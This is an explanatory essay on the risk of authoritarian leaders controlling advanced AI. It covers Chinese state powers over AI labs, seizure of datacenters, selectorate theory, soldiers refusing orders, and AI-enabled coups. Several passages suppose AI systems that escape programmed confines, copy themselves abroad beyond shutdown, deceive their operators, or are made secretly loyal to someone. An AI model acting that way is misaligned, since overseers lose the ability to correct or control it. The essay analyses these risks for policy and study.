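# Advanced AI under authoritarian leaders: the worry, the evidence about their ethical standards, and what democracies can do

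## What the worry is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Whoever controlled it would have a great deal of power. The worry is that some heads of government will control AGI, will not follow the standards that democracies impose on their own leaders, and will use AGI to do grave and lasting harm. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI instead concerns accidents, terrorists, or machines that escape human control.

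People who share this worry often mean different things by it. Some are thinking of one country, usually China, some of a type of government, and some of any leader who escapes supervision.

### Terms

Writers define AGI differently. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the term for a system that does at least as well as 90 percent of skilled adults on many kinds of mental work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets a higher standard. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The difference matters politically because software as good as a government's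 better civil servants could let it run its offices with fewer staff, while Amodei's version would give it capabilities no ruler has ever had.

"Transformative AI" means AI whose effects on the economy and the balance of power could be as large as those of the industrial revolution. A system could be transformative without being general, for instance if it were superb at hacking and weapons design but mediocre at everything else.

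Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or operators intend, whether or not those goals are good. For example, an AI that ran a secret police force as its commanders intended would be aligned with them.

Under an authoritarian government, voters cannot remove their leaders in free elections, and no independent court or free press constrains those leaders. "Totalitarian" is a narrower term. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan reserves it for regimes that set out to remake how a whole population behaves, as Stalin's and Mao's did, and classifies China after Mao as merely authoritarian.

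Political scientists grade governments by degree. The best-known effort is the Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem. Each year about 4,200 scholars and country experts score more than 600 attributes of political life, in a dataset that covers 202 countries and territories, as the University of Technology Sydney's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026) explains. The attributes fall under five principles: electoral, liberal, deliberative, participatory and egalitarian. V-Dem then sorts countries into four classes. Democracy Without Borders, an advocacy group, lists the totals for 2025:

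- 31 liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures restrain the government between elections
- 56 electoral democracies, where elections are free but those restraints are weaker
- 57 electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair
- 35 closed autocracies, which do not let voters choose between parties for the top office

The United States was one of the countries that moved. In the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, it lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score on the liberal democracy index fell by 24 percent in one year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*.

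These scores rest on expert judgement, and people dispute them. More importantly here, they measure how a government treats people and what restrains it, but not what its leader would do without those restraints.

### Five claims in a row

Power held by a few people is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could ruin a civilisation, sensibly requires anyone who predicts disaster from concentrated power to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Meeting that test for authoritarian leaders and AGI takes five claims.

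1. A ruler gets control of an advanced AI system.
2. The AI obeys the ruler.
3. With the AI, the ruler no longer needs other people's cooperation.
4. The ruler's standards permit grave harm.
5. The result lasts for a very long time, or spreads to other countries.

The full worry requires all five claims to be true, so it fails if any one of them is false or can be made false. Suppose someone gave each claim a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be about 59 percent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the calculation only shows how much less likely a series of likely-sounding claims can be than each claim alone. A smaller version of the worry may survive even if the full one fails, because a ruler who held power for ten years could still kill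 a great many people in that time.

The claim about cooperation makes this worry specific to AI. Nuclear weapons gave rulers power over other states, but a ruler with a nuclear arsenal still needs police officers, clerks and tax collectors. Amodei argues that autocracies today can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that powerful AI would remove this limit. Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026) makes the same argument.

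*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, for two reasons. A regime can threaten a general or imprison an official's family, but it cannot frighten software, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense. The regime would also face growing numbers of citizens who had lost their jobs to automation. The first reason seems weaker than the second. A ruler does not need to frighten a machine if training alone makes it comply, and whether training can do that is a technical question that political theory cannot settle. Angry citizens are a real difficulty, but only for a ruler who still depends on them in some way or whom they can still hurt.

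An AI that obeyed nobody would be a different danger, and writers on the subject mostly treat it separately. Amodei discusses it under "autonomy risks", apart from the misuse of AI to seize power. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes of "rogue AIs" that would carry out harmful goals whether or not any human intended the outcome, so his term partly covers both dangers. Better alignment techniques make a rogue AI less likely, but they also make an authoritarian ruler's AI more dependable. Failed alignment would be little comfort to the ruler's subjects, though. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether AGI could make institutions permanent, concludes that if people kept building stronger systems without learning to align them, misaligned AI would probably end up in charge.

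AGI could also endanger free societies by weakening the state. Bullock and colleagues use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which free societies live between a state too strong for its citizens and one too weak to govern. AGI could push a country out on either side, by giving officials new means of surveillance or by giving private groups abilities that the state cannot match. The worry about authoritarian leaders covers only the first danger, and spreading AGI as widely as possible to prevent it might cause the second.

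A regime doesn't have to conquer anyone to become permanent, which is why the last claim joins the two outcomes with an "or". Amodei imagines several states, each with powerful AI and none able to overcome the rest. Each could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

### Worse people, or fewer limits

"Different ethical standards" can mean two things. Authoritarian leaders may be worse people, willing to do things to others that a democratic leader would refuse to do even with nobody watching. Or they may be similar people with fewer limits on them, and a democratic leader would go as far if voters, judges and journalists didn't restrain them. Strictly speaking, only the first is about a leader's ethical standards, but people mix the two when they talk about "their standards" and "ours".

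The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if the president of an old democracy acquired an AI that made the courts and the legislature irrelevant. If democratic leaders differ from dictators in character, the citizens would have lost a safeguard they seldom needed, but if the difference lies in the limits on their power, the citizens would now be in roughly the position of a dictator's subjects. The remedies differ too, because bad character is a reason to keep AGI away from certain governments, while missing limits are a reason to build limits around every government that has AGI, including one's own.

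Amodei's argument depends mostly on the second reading. He thinks the scruples of the soldiers and police officers who receive the orders hold back repression, and that the dictator's own scruples play little part. He expects some of the same trouble in democracies, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from using its army and intelligence services against its own population.

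Some evidence supports this view. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government, across ten stages from design to use. The same features appeared regardless of regime, including overreliance on automation, the merging of large stores of personal data, and gaps in oversight. The systems did not have to be advanced or even accurate to enable these practices. This is evidence against dividing governments neatly into those that misuse AI and those that don't. But it is weak evidence about leaders' character, because a system's design does not show how far the leader behind it would go. Both readings may be true, since a political system without free elections might promote ruthless people and then fail to restrain them.

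### How the idea developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described most of this worry in 2002. His paper *Existential Risks* lists a "repressive totalitarian global regime" among the ways humanity could lose most of its potential. He wrote that a small group could establish one if it controlled the first superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) and could choose its goals. The paper lists a superintelligence with badly programmed goals as a separate risk.

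Caplan argued that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, except Nazi Germany, ended because new leaders lost the will to continue them. He therefore feared technologies that would solve this succession problem, such as brain scans to expose secret sceptics, genetic screening, and longer lives for dictators. Later writers cite his chapter for the worry, but it mentions AI only in a footnote, as a possibility that Bostrom had raised. Caplan was unconvinced, because he thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country to achieve such a breakthrough could keep it to itself for long enough to realign world politics.

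Those later writers turned from how a regime keeps power to how it might fix its values in place, which they call lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values without loss and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years. The argument applies to good values as well as bad ones, and deals mainly with what is feasible rather than what is likely. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses the obstacles at length. A regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then end outside competition, internal resistance and social change, which the profile calls a tall order.

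Amodei brought the idea to a wider public in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Most of the essay is about AI's benefits, but he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy as he expected it to favour health, since it would improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposed that an "entente" of democracies gain a clear lead in AI and deny rivals the means to catch up. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this strategy was fundamentally flawed and against the United States' own security interests.

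*The Adolescence of Technology*, a darker essay, followed on 26 January 2026 and runs to 38 pages, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In it, Amodei argues that repression at home combined with AI-won dominance abroad could produce a global totalitarian dictatorship. In May his company, Anthropic, published a policy paper on the same concern. The paper describes one version of 2028 in which democracies hold a commanding lead and another in which China's ruling party is close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. Anthropic asked American policymakers to act to bring about the first.

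### Amodei's ranking

In his January essay, Amodei ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression.

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is the top concern. China is second only to the United States in AI and is the country most likely to overtake it. Its government is autocratic and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Amodei writes that he has no animosity toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer.

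Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI next. He wants to arm them because he sees no other way to counter autocracies, but he notes that the safeguards against abuse are already eroding in some of them. Other non-democratic countries with large datacenters rank below these democracies. They cannot build frontier models, but they could seize the datacenters on their soil and run such models there. AI companies rank last because they lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state, though they have the models, the expertise and daily contact with as many as hundreds of millions of users. Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say this.

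Anthropic urges the US government to tighten limits on chip sales and act against distillation (training one model on another's outputs), both of which would hold back the Chinese firms it competes with. It also sells to the US government. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that some critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration service track migrants. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, called Amodei's picture of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic".

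That last charge fits the entente better than it fits the ranking, which does put democracies second. A commercial interest does not make the ranking wrong, and people with no stake in Anthropic can check the reasons for placing the CCP first. The size of the gap between first and second place is much more a matter of judgement. V-Dem downgraded the United States after the essay came out, which is a reason to think the gap is smaller than Amodei does.

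In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind. So if AGI arrived soon, the first government able to take control of it would probably be one from Amodei's second tier.

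## How a ruler gets control of an advanced AI system

Companies build the most capable AI models, so a ruler who wants one has to get it from a company. The ruler can use the state's authority over domestic firms, seize a foreign firm's datacenter inside the country, or, in a democracy, take over a private project under emergency or procurement law. A ruler can also bypass the law by stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or by distillation (training another model to imitate it).

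Anyone who has a model's weights and enough specialised chips can run it. Building its successor also takes the researchers, their training code and data, what they learned from failed experiments, and usually newer chips. A ruler could therefore have a very capable AI and still depend on other people to build the next one.

### China's power over its own companies

The law that foreign governments cite most often is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Article 16 lets officers with the right papers enter restricted places, question people and examine files, and Article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment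 and buildings, which they must later return and pay for. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention under Article 28, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

A model's weights are files, so an agency that wanted a copy could plausibly rely on Articles 14 and 16. Article 8 requires respect for human rights and lawful interests, and Article 27 gives anyone the right to report abuses. But those reports go to "the relevant authorities", and the law does not require an agency to get a court's approval before it demands help. It also does not specify whether "assistance" could include training a new model to order. The law is evidence of what the agencies may ask for, but they do not publish their demands, so it is unclear how often they ask.

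The Communist Party also operates inside companies. Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires companies to have a party organisation, as the party's constitution provides, and to supply the "necessary conditions" for its activities. The constitution applies this requirement to companies with at least three party members. Article 4 of the same law leaves the choice of managers and other important decisions to shareholders, so the party has less formal power than people often suppose. In state-owned enterprises, the party's constitution lets the party committee decide major matters. In private firms, which include most of the leading AI labs, the committee is meant to guide the company and monitor its compliance with the law. It may have much more influence in practice, especially if a senior executive runs it.

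The state also buys small stakes, known as golden shares, that carry rights out of proportion to their size. *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that a state entity linked to China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. The newspaper's sources said the aim was to tighten control over content at Alibaba's video site and web browser. The subsidiary appointed a new director who shares a name with a mid-level official at the regulator. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang explains that similar stakes in Sina and in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, let the government appoint a director and veto important decisions. These deals concern media businesses, and The Irish Times found it unclear what rights the government would gain in many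 of them. A golden share would be a cheap way for the state to get a seat on an AI lab's board, but these cases don't show the state using one for that purpose.

The best public example of Beijing's power over an AI company is Manus, which makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. Manus was founded in Beijing and announced a move to Singapore in July 2025, as many Chinese firms do to distance themselves from China. In December, Meta announced that it was buying the company. The Chinese government then barred Manus's two cofounders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reported that China's top planning agency prohibited the purchase on 27 April 2026 and gave no reasons. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", and had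 said earlier that most of Manus's employees were in Singapore. In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, called this a rare unwinding of a high-profile cross-border technology deal, reportedly priced at $2 billion.

So Beijing undid a sale between an American buyer and a company based in Singapore, and the founders' presence in China probably helped. The government has since extended its limits on foreign travel, which used to apply mostly to executives of state firms, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. Since early 2026, top AI staff at private firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. In September, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the limits now covered some founders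 of well-known startups, and that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, and they did not describe a total ban.

New exit rules took effect the same month. Citizens who break the regulations on technology imports and exports may lose the right to leave China if officials think they endanger "industrial or technological security". This phrase, like others in the rules, gives officials wide discretion. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would learn how China applies the rules only from actual cases. The controls could also backfire if ambitious researchers decide to leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій.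 Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report.

### How closely the party directs its labs

All of this is evidence that the party can stop an AI company from doing something, but there is much less evidence that it tells the labs what to build. When the private lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by their own developers' success, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). They invited leading AI figures to high-level party meetings and urged local governments to speed up the use of AI only after the release. They would have had less reason to be surprised if they had been directing the work closely.

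*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes an older example of this pattern. In 1984, engineers founded Stone, China's first private computer company. It quickly overtook the state's own projects to write software for Chinese characters, and ministries and state-owned enterprises became its first big customers.

The labs may also do things that the authorities dislike. According to a Gizmodo story cited by InternetUA, in September 2026 the internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the country's leading labs, on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude, a model made by their American competitor Anthropic. That account is third-hand and the suspicion may be wrong. If it is right, the regulator was looking into the practice after the labs had already sent queries to Claude.

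This independence has no legal protection, though. The Chinese constitution rules out any challenge to the party's leadership, as Bequelin points out, and the authorities have consistently blocked independent organising. A lab that refused an order would have no opposition party, free newspaper or independent court to turn to. The party could therefore probably take over a Chinese lab within days. Keeping the lab productive would be harder, because researchers could work badly even if they were barred from leaving, and a takeover wouldn't supply the advanced chips the lab lacks.

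### Seizing a datacenter in the Gulf

A ruler whose country has no leading AI company could seize somebody else's computers. This is why Amodei's ranking includes non-democratic countries with large datacenters, and the Gulf monarchies are the obvious case. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, on a campus planned for five gigawatts. Under the plan, the Emirati company G42 builds the cluster, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In November 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt datacenter in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a firm created by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Because the local partners have such close ties to the state, a seizure might require little more than the local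 company locking the foreign one out.

A ruler who controls a territory can send police into a building there and use a decree to change who manages it. In July 2023, for example, Vladimir Putin put the Russian businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg under temporary state management. Carlsberg responded by ending the licences that let its Russian subsidiary, Baltika, brew its international brands, but Baltika could still make beer.

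A datacenter would lose more of its value without its operator. The American company could keep the weights encrypted and hold the keys abroad, erase the weights remotely when trouble started, or never put its best model there. A Gulf ruler would also risk angering the United States, which supplies the chips and much of the region's military protection.

If the ruler did get a readable copy of the weights, the seized building would also be useful for research, because the chips that run a model can train one. But the people who know how to train a frontier model would be in California, along with their code and unpublished results, and the United States would presumably stop selling the ruler chips. The model would stay roughly as good as it was when seized, while its competitors improved. That would be a serious handicap against a foreign power, but perhaps not against the ruler's own subjects,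 who would have nothing comparable.

This reassurance gets weaker as models get stronger. AI research is intellectual work, so a ruler who seized enough chips running a true AGI might be able to use it to develop its successor. It is uncertain how far the AGI could get without new hardware, but being able to run one of today's models helps much less with building the next one than it would with AGI.

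### Taking over a private project in a democracy

The American government has several legal ways to take control of a company's AI. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress renews periodically, lets the president require firms to put national defence contracts ahead of other work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is unsettled whether the act could force a company to retrain a model or remove its safeguards, and this became a practical question in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of Claude.

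A government can also gain influence over a company by buying a stake in it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A Chinese golden share of 1 percent can come with a director and a veto, so the size of a government's stake is a poor guide to how much control it has.

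American presidents' attempts to seize private companies outright have had mixed results. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no power to do this without authorization from Congress. Presidents had more success when Congress supported them. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law passed the year before, and the government ran them until 1920. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further by making a government commission the owner of nearly all facilities for producing the material for nuclear bombs.

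A president who acted alone could therefore well lose in court, and the government would have to pay compensation even if he won. The researchers could also resign, so an American lab is harder to take over intact than a Chinese one whose staff need permission to travel.

Courts take time, however. Even the *Youngstown* decision, which was very fast for the Supreme Court, came 55 days after the seizure. At the speeds Amodei expects of powerful AI, each copy could do about 18 months to 15 years of human work in that time. Winning the case would be little use to the company if the president had by then become powerful enough to ignore the ruling. And if Congress approved the takeover, the courts might have no reason to object. An elected leader would then control the AI lawfully, and how safe that was would depend on the conditions Congress had attached.

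### Whether authority over a company gives control of its AI

Each of these routes ends with a ruler in charge of a company or a building. *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the article that questions the loyalty of machines, also doubts that this amounts to control over the AI itself, because an autonomous AI agent is immune to threats and can move or copy itself to another country, where the security police have no authority. One of its examples is decentralised AI, in which agents run on blockchain networks and manage their own money and computing power, out of reach of any one government. It also argues that a regime that relies on economic growth for its legitimacy would be exposed to the booms and busts of a global AI race. The article considers democracies just as unable to govern such systems, and argues that worrying about AI in the wrong hands misses the point.

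An AI system's immunity to threats matters little while its operator can switch it off, delete it or retrain it when it misbehaves. A police state may do this faster than a democracy, since it can cut the power to a datacenter without waiting for a lawsuit. But switching a system off works only if the state has noticed that something is wrong and knows where all the copies are. Copies that have spread abroad are a problem for any government.

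Gardels (2026), the editor of the magazine Noema, takes the opposite view of China in *Why China Will Rule AI*. Gardels argues that open societies have no central institution able to control AI, whereas China has the Communist Party, which will act against any machine that threatens its dominance. As evidence, the essay quotes a September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. Chen warned of cyberattacks, espionage, threats to political and ideological security, and what the minister called military struggle.

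The quotations support a narrower conclusion than the one Gardels draws. Chen describes hostile forces spreading rumours with deepfakes, and foreign states and groups using AI to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. These dangers come mostly from people using AI against the party, which has long experience of controlling people. An AI that deceives its own operators is a technical problem that a strong central authority doesn't solve. Gardels also describes current AIs as "demonstrably capable of escaping their programmed confines", and Chinese models are probably no exception.

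State control of an AI system also doesn't guarantee that the ruler controls it. China's intelligence law gives its powers to agencies and separates civilian from military intelligence. Only the Central Military Commission directs the military side, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. Xi Jinping heads both that commission and the party's national security commission, so formally both lines of command end with him. In practice, he would depend on the officers and engineers who ran the system, any of whom might keep a copy or make the AI secretly loyal to someone else.

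A ruler would also need the people working on the AI to report bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, which turned out to be Covid-19. An engineer who found signs that the leader's AI was deceptive would have reason to fear similar treatment and keep quiet, especially if the engineer's family needed official permission to leave the country.

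## Why a ruler with AI needs fewer people's consent

Amodei thinks AI could free a ruler from needing other people's cooperation, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, describes how states depend on ordinary citizens as well as on officials.

How much difference AI would make depends on what rulers have to do now to keep the people they need on their side.

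### What loyalty costs

Selectorate theory is the best-known formal account of whose support a leader needs. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) presents it as a game between a leader, a challenger and the people who choose between them. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine how many votes make a winning coalition. In an autocracy, the selectorate might be the members of the ruling party, and the winning coalition a few powerful people among them.

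The leader has a pool of money to spend on rewards and keeps whatever is left. Some rewards are public goods, such as the rule of law and national security, which benefit everyone. Others are private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, which go only to the people the leader chooses.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in society. A leader who needs only 10 supporters can instead pay them $100 each, which they will prefer. If the leader needs 100 supporters, the payment falls to $10 each, so they will prefer the public good. The two rewards are equal at 50 supporters. Below that number, the leader has no reason to provide the public good, even if millions of people would each gain $20 from it.

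A challenger can offer the current leader's supporters a fortune to change sides but can't credibly promise to keep them on afterwards. Once in office, the new leader will choose the W members of the selectorate he likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. A defector therefore has a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition and a 1 − W/S risk of losing private rewards for good.

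Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, give a simple version of the condition for loyalty. In slightly different notation, a supporter stays if

C − B ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × P

B is the value of everything the supporter gets from the leader this year, and P is the part of B that comes from private goods. C is the value of the challenger's best offer for this year. δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much people value next year's rewards compared with this year's. The left side is the immediate gain from defecting, and the right side is the supporter's expected loss in later years. Without its small extra term for personal liking, the 2002 paper's condition reduces to the same formula.

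The $1,000 example shows how this works if the selectorate has 1,000 members and δ is 0.9. If the leader needs 10 supporters, the challenger can offer each of them $100, but a defector would have only a 1 percent chance of a place in the new coalition. The leader can therefore keep all ten loyal for about $10.09 each per year, or $101 in total, which leaves $899. If the leader needs 100 supporters, the public good is the best reward either side can offer, and supporters who defected would still enjoy it like everyone else. They have no private rewards to lose, so P is zero and the leader has to spend the entire $1,000 to match the challenger.

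The full model is less extreme. In it, people value each extra unit of a reward less than the last, so leaders provide a mixture of rewards. Leaders with small coalitions still spend less on their supporters and keep more for themselves.

A leader pays supporters least when they are few and easy to replace, so the size of the selectorate also matters. If the ten supporters came from a selectorate of only 20, each would have an even chance of a place under the challenger, and the leader would have to pay them $18.18 each.

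AI that could do the supporters' jobs would reduce W. If W fell from 100 to 10 in this example, the leader would stop providing the public good, and everyone outside the coalition would lose it without having done anything differently.

### Revenue without workers

Rulers also need people to work and pay taxes. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, public goods make citizens more productive, which raises tax revenue. Some of these goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also help citizens organise a revolt. A leader who fears a revolution can therefore provide more of these goods to satisfy people, or fewer to make organising harder.

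The choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the model, governments whose income needed little labour from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, tended to respond to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian. Governments without such income tended to provide more public goods and become more democratic. *Gradual Disempowerment* also uses oil states as an example of governments that depend less on their citizens. Like oil, an economy run by AI would provide income that needs little labour from citizens, and it could bring in far more money.

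Leaders would like to shrink their coalitions even without AI, but their supporters resist because any of them might be dropped. Saddam Hussein overcame this resistance by taking his supporters by surprise. On 22 July 1979, six days after he became president of Iraq, he called the country's leading figures to a meeting and announced that he had discovered a plot. He named 68 of those present as conspirators, one at a time, and had each leave the room. The regime later executed 22 of them, and most observers think Hussein invented the plot. Those he didn't name cheered him. But he still needed armed guards willing to remove the men who wouldn't leave.

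Some political scientists doubt that the theory describes autocracies well. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* calls it "a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule". Where no formal procedure for replacing the leader exists or matters, it is hard to identify the selectorate and the winning coalition, let alone measure them. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) has since used V-Dem's data to build a measure of W, the size of the winning coalition. This measure generally did better than eight standard measures of regime type at explaining what governments provide, including among non-democracies. That supports the theory's predictions about rewards more than its predictions about how long leaders last.

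However, regimes with larger and more varied support lasted longer in a study covering 1789 to 2020, which Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026) review in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*. An otherwise average regime had about a 10 percent chance of collapsing in the following year if it relied on one social group, and less than 4 percent if it relied on ten or more. Larger coalitions seemed to reduce the danger from popular uprisings but not from coups. The study counts broad social groups and follows regimes rather than individual leaders, so it doesn't directly contradict selectorate theory. But it suggests that a ruler who used AI to do without supporters would be taking a risk, at least until the AI could put down an uprising by itself.

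### When soldiers refuse

Soldiers have often refused to save a dictator. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, identified 40 occasions between 1946 and 2014 when mostly peaceful crowds demanded political change, the police could not contain them, and the dictator turned to the army. The army used large-scale violence against the protesters in 19 cases, declined to or sided with them in 15, and staged a coup in six. In 1989, for instance, the East German and Czechoslovak armies stayed in their barracks, and in Tunisia in 2011 soldiers climbed out of their armoured vehicles to take pictures with the demonstrators.

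The dictator fell within a year in 13 of the 15 cases where the army refused to use force, and after all six coups. But 12 of the 19 dictators whose armies used force also fell within a year. An army's obedience therefore helped rulers less than one might expect, and its true effect may be even smaller, because officers are more likely to abandon a ruler who is already losing.

Conscience was only one reason for refusing. The same researchers studied Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989 more closely. According to the German research institute GIGA, they found that dictators fell because they could not credibly promise military leaders money and political rewards or threaten them with severe enough punishment. This is close to what selectorate theory would predict. A ruler with an AI army would not have to bargain with generals or overcome soldiers' scruples.

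A refusal can also fail completely. On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian received orders to send 15,000 soldiers of China's 38th Group Army into Beijing, where students were occupying Tiananmen Square. According to the trial transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he objected that the protests were a political problem and that soldiers could not separate "good people and bad people" in a crowd. He warned that whoever carried out the order might become a "sinner of history". He said his superiors could dismiss him, but he would not command the operation.

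They insisted that he at least pass the order on, so he telephoned it to the army's political commissar and left the others to decide who would lead. The troops went in without him and killed hundreds of unarmed protesters in and around the square. Croissant and colleagues mention isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with the demonstrators, but no intact unit changed sides. A military court tried Xu on 17 March 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025). He told the court he had thought his army should carry out the order, but he was unwilling to take part himself.

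### Twenty decisions or one

Replacing officers like Xu with AI could make refusal less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. A ruler orders 20 units to fire on a crowd, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent, so the chance that at least one refuses is about 88 percent. If a single AI system runs all 20 units and also has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal is 10 percent.

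On average, two units refuse in each case. The human refusals are spread out, so at least one unit usually refuses, whereas the AI units either all refuse or all comply.

Whether this helps the ruler depends on how many refusals it takes to stop the massacre. If one is enough, using AI reduces the ruler's chance of failure from 88 to 10 percent. Xu's case suggests that it often takes more. If it takes five, the human units would stop the massacre only about 4 percent of the time, so the AI, at 10 percent, would be less dependable for the ruler than they are.

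But real soldiers don't decide independently. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI systems could undermine civilian control of armed forces, draws on research showing that visible signs of who has control and support influence units. One refusal can therefore lead to others, so the chance of a large mutiny is higher than 4 percent. If an AI system runs every unit, there is no one to start such a chain.

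An AI trained to refuse could also protect the crowd. A model that would not fire on peaceful protesters would refuse in every unit and every city, so the ruler couldn't get around it by giving the order to another officer. But the ruler would probably find out beforehand. A general may not know in advance whether he will give the order to shoot, while engineers can test a model in thousands of simulated protests and retrain it if it refuses. The training would therefore protect people only if the ruler could neither undo it nor get a different model.

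### Three routes to power without supporters

The research organisation Forethought has made the most detailed case that AI could free leaders from needing supporters. Its *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. A dictator already in power could use the same methods to keep it and to get rid of the remaining people who might remove him. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that this kind of consolidation is probably more plausible than a coup.

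The first mechanism is to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. Forethought does not expect AI to obey leaders slavishly by default, and it expects pressure to make military systems follow the law, but it worries about cases where the law and the leader conflict. In one of its scenarios, a country under threat hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both, with no clear rule about which comes first, and the robots follow some illegal orders. This conflict would arise less often in an autocracy, because the ruler can usually change the law.

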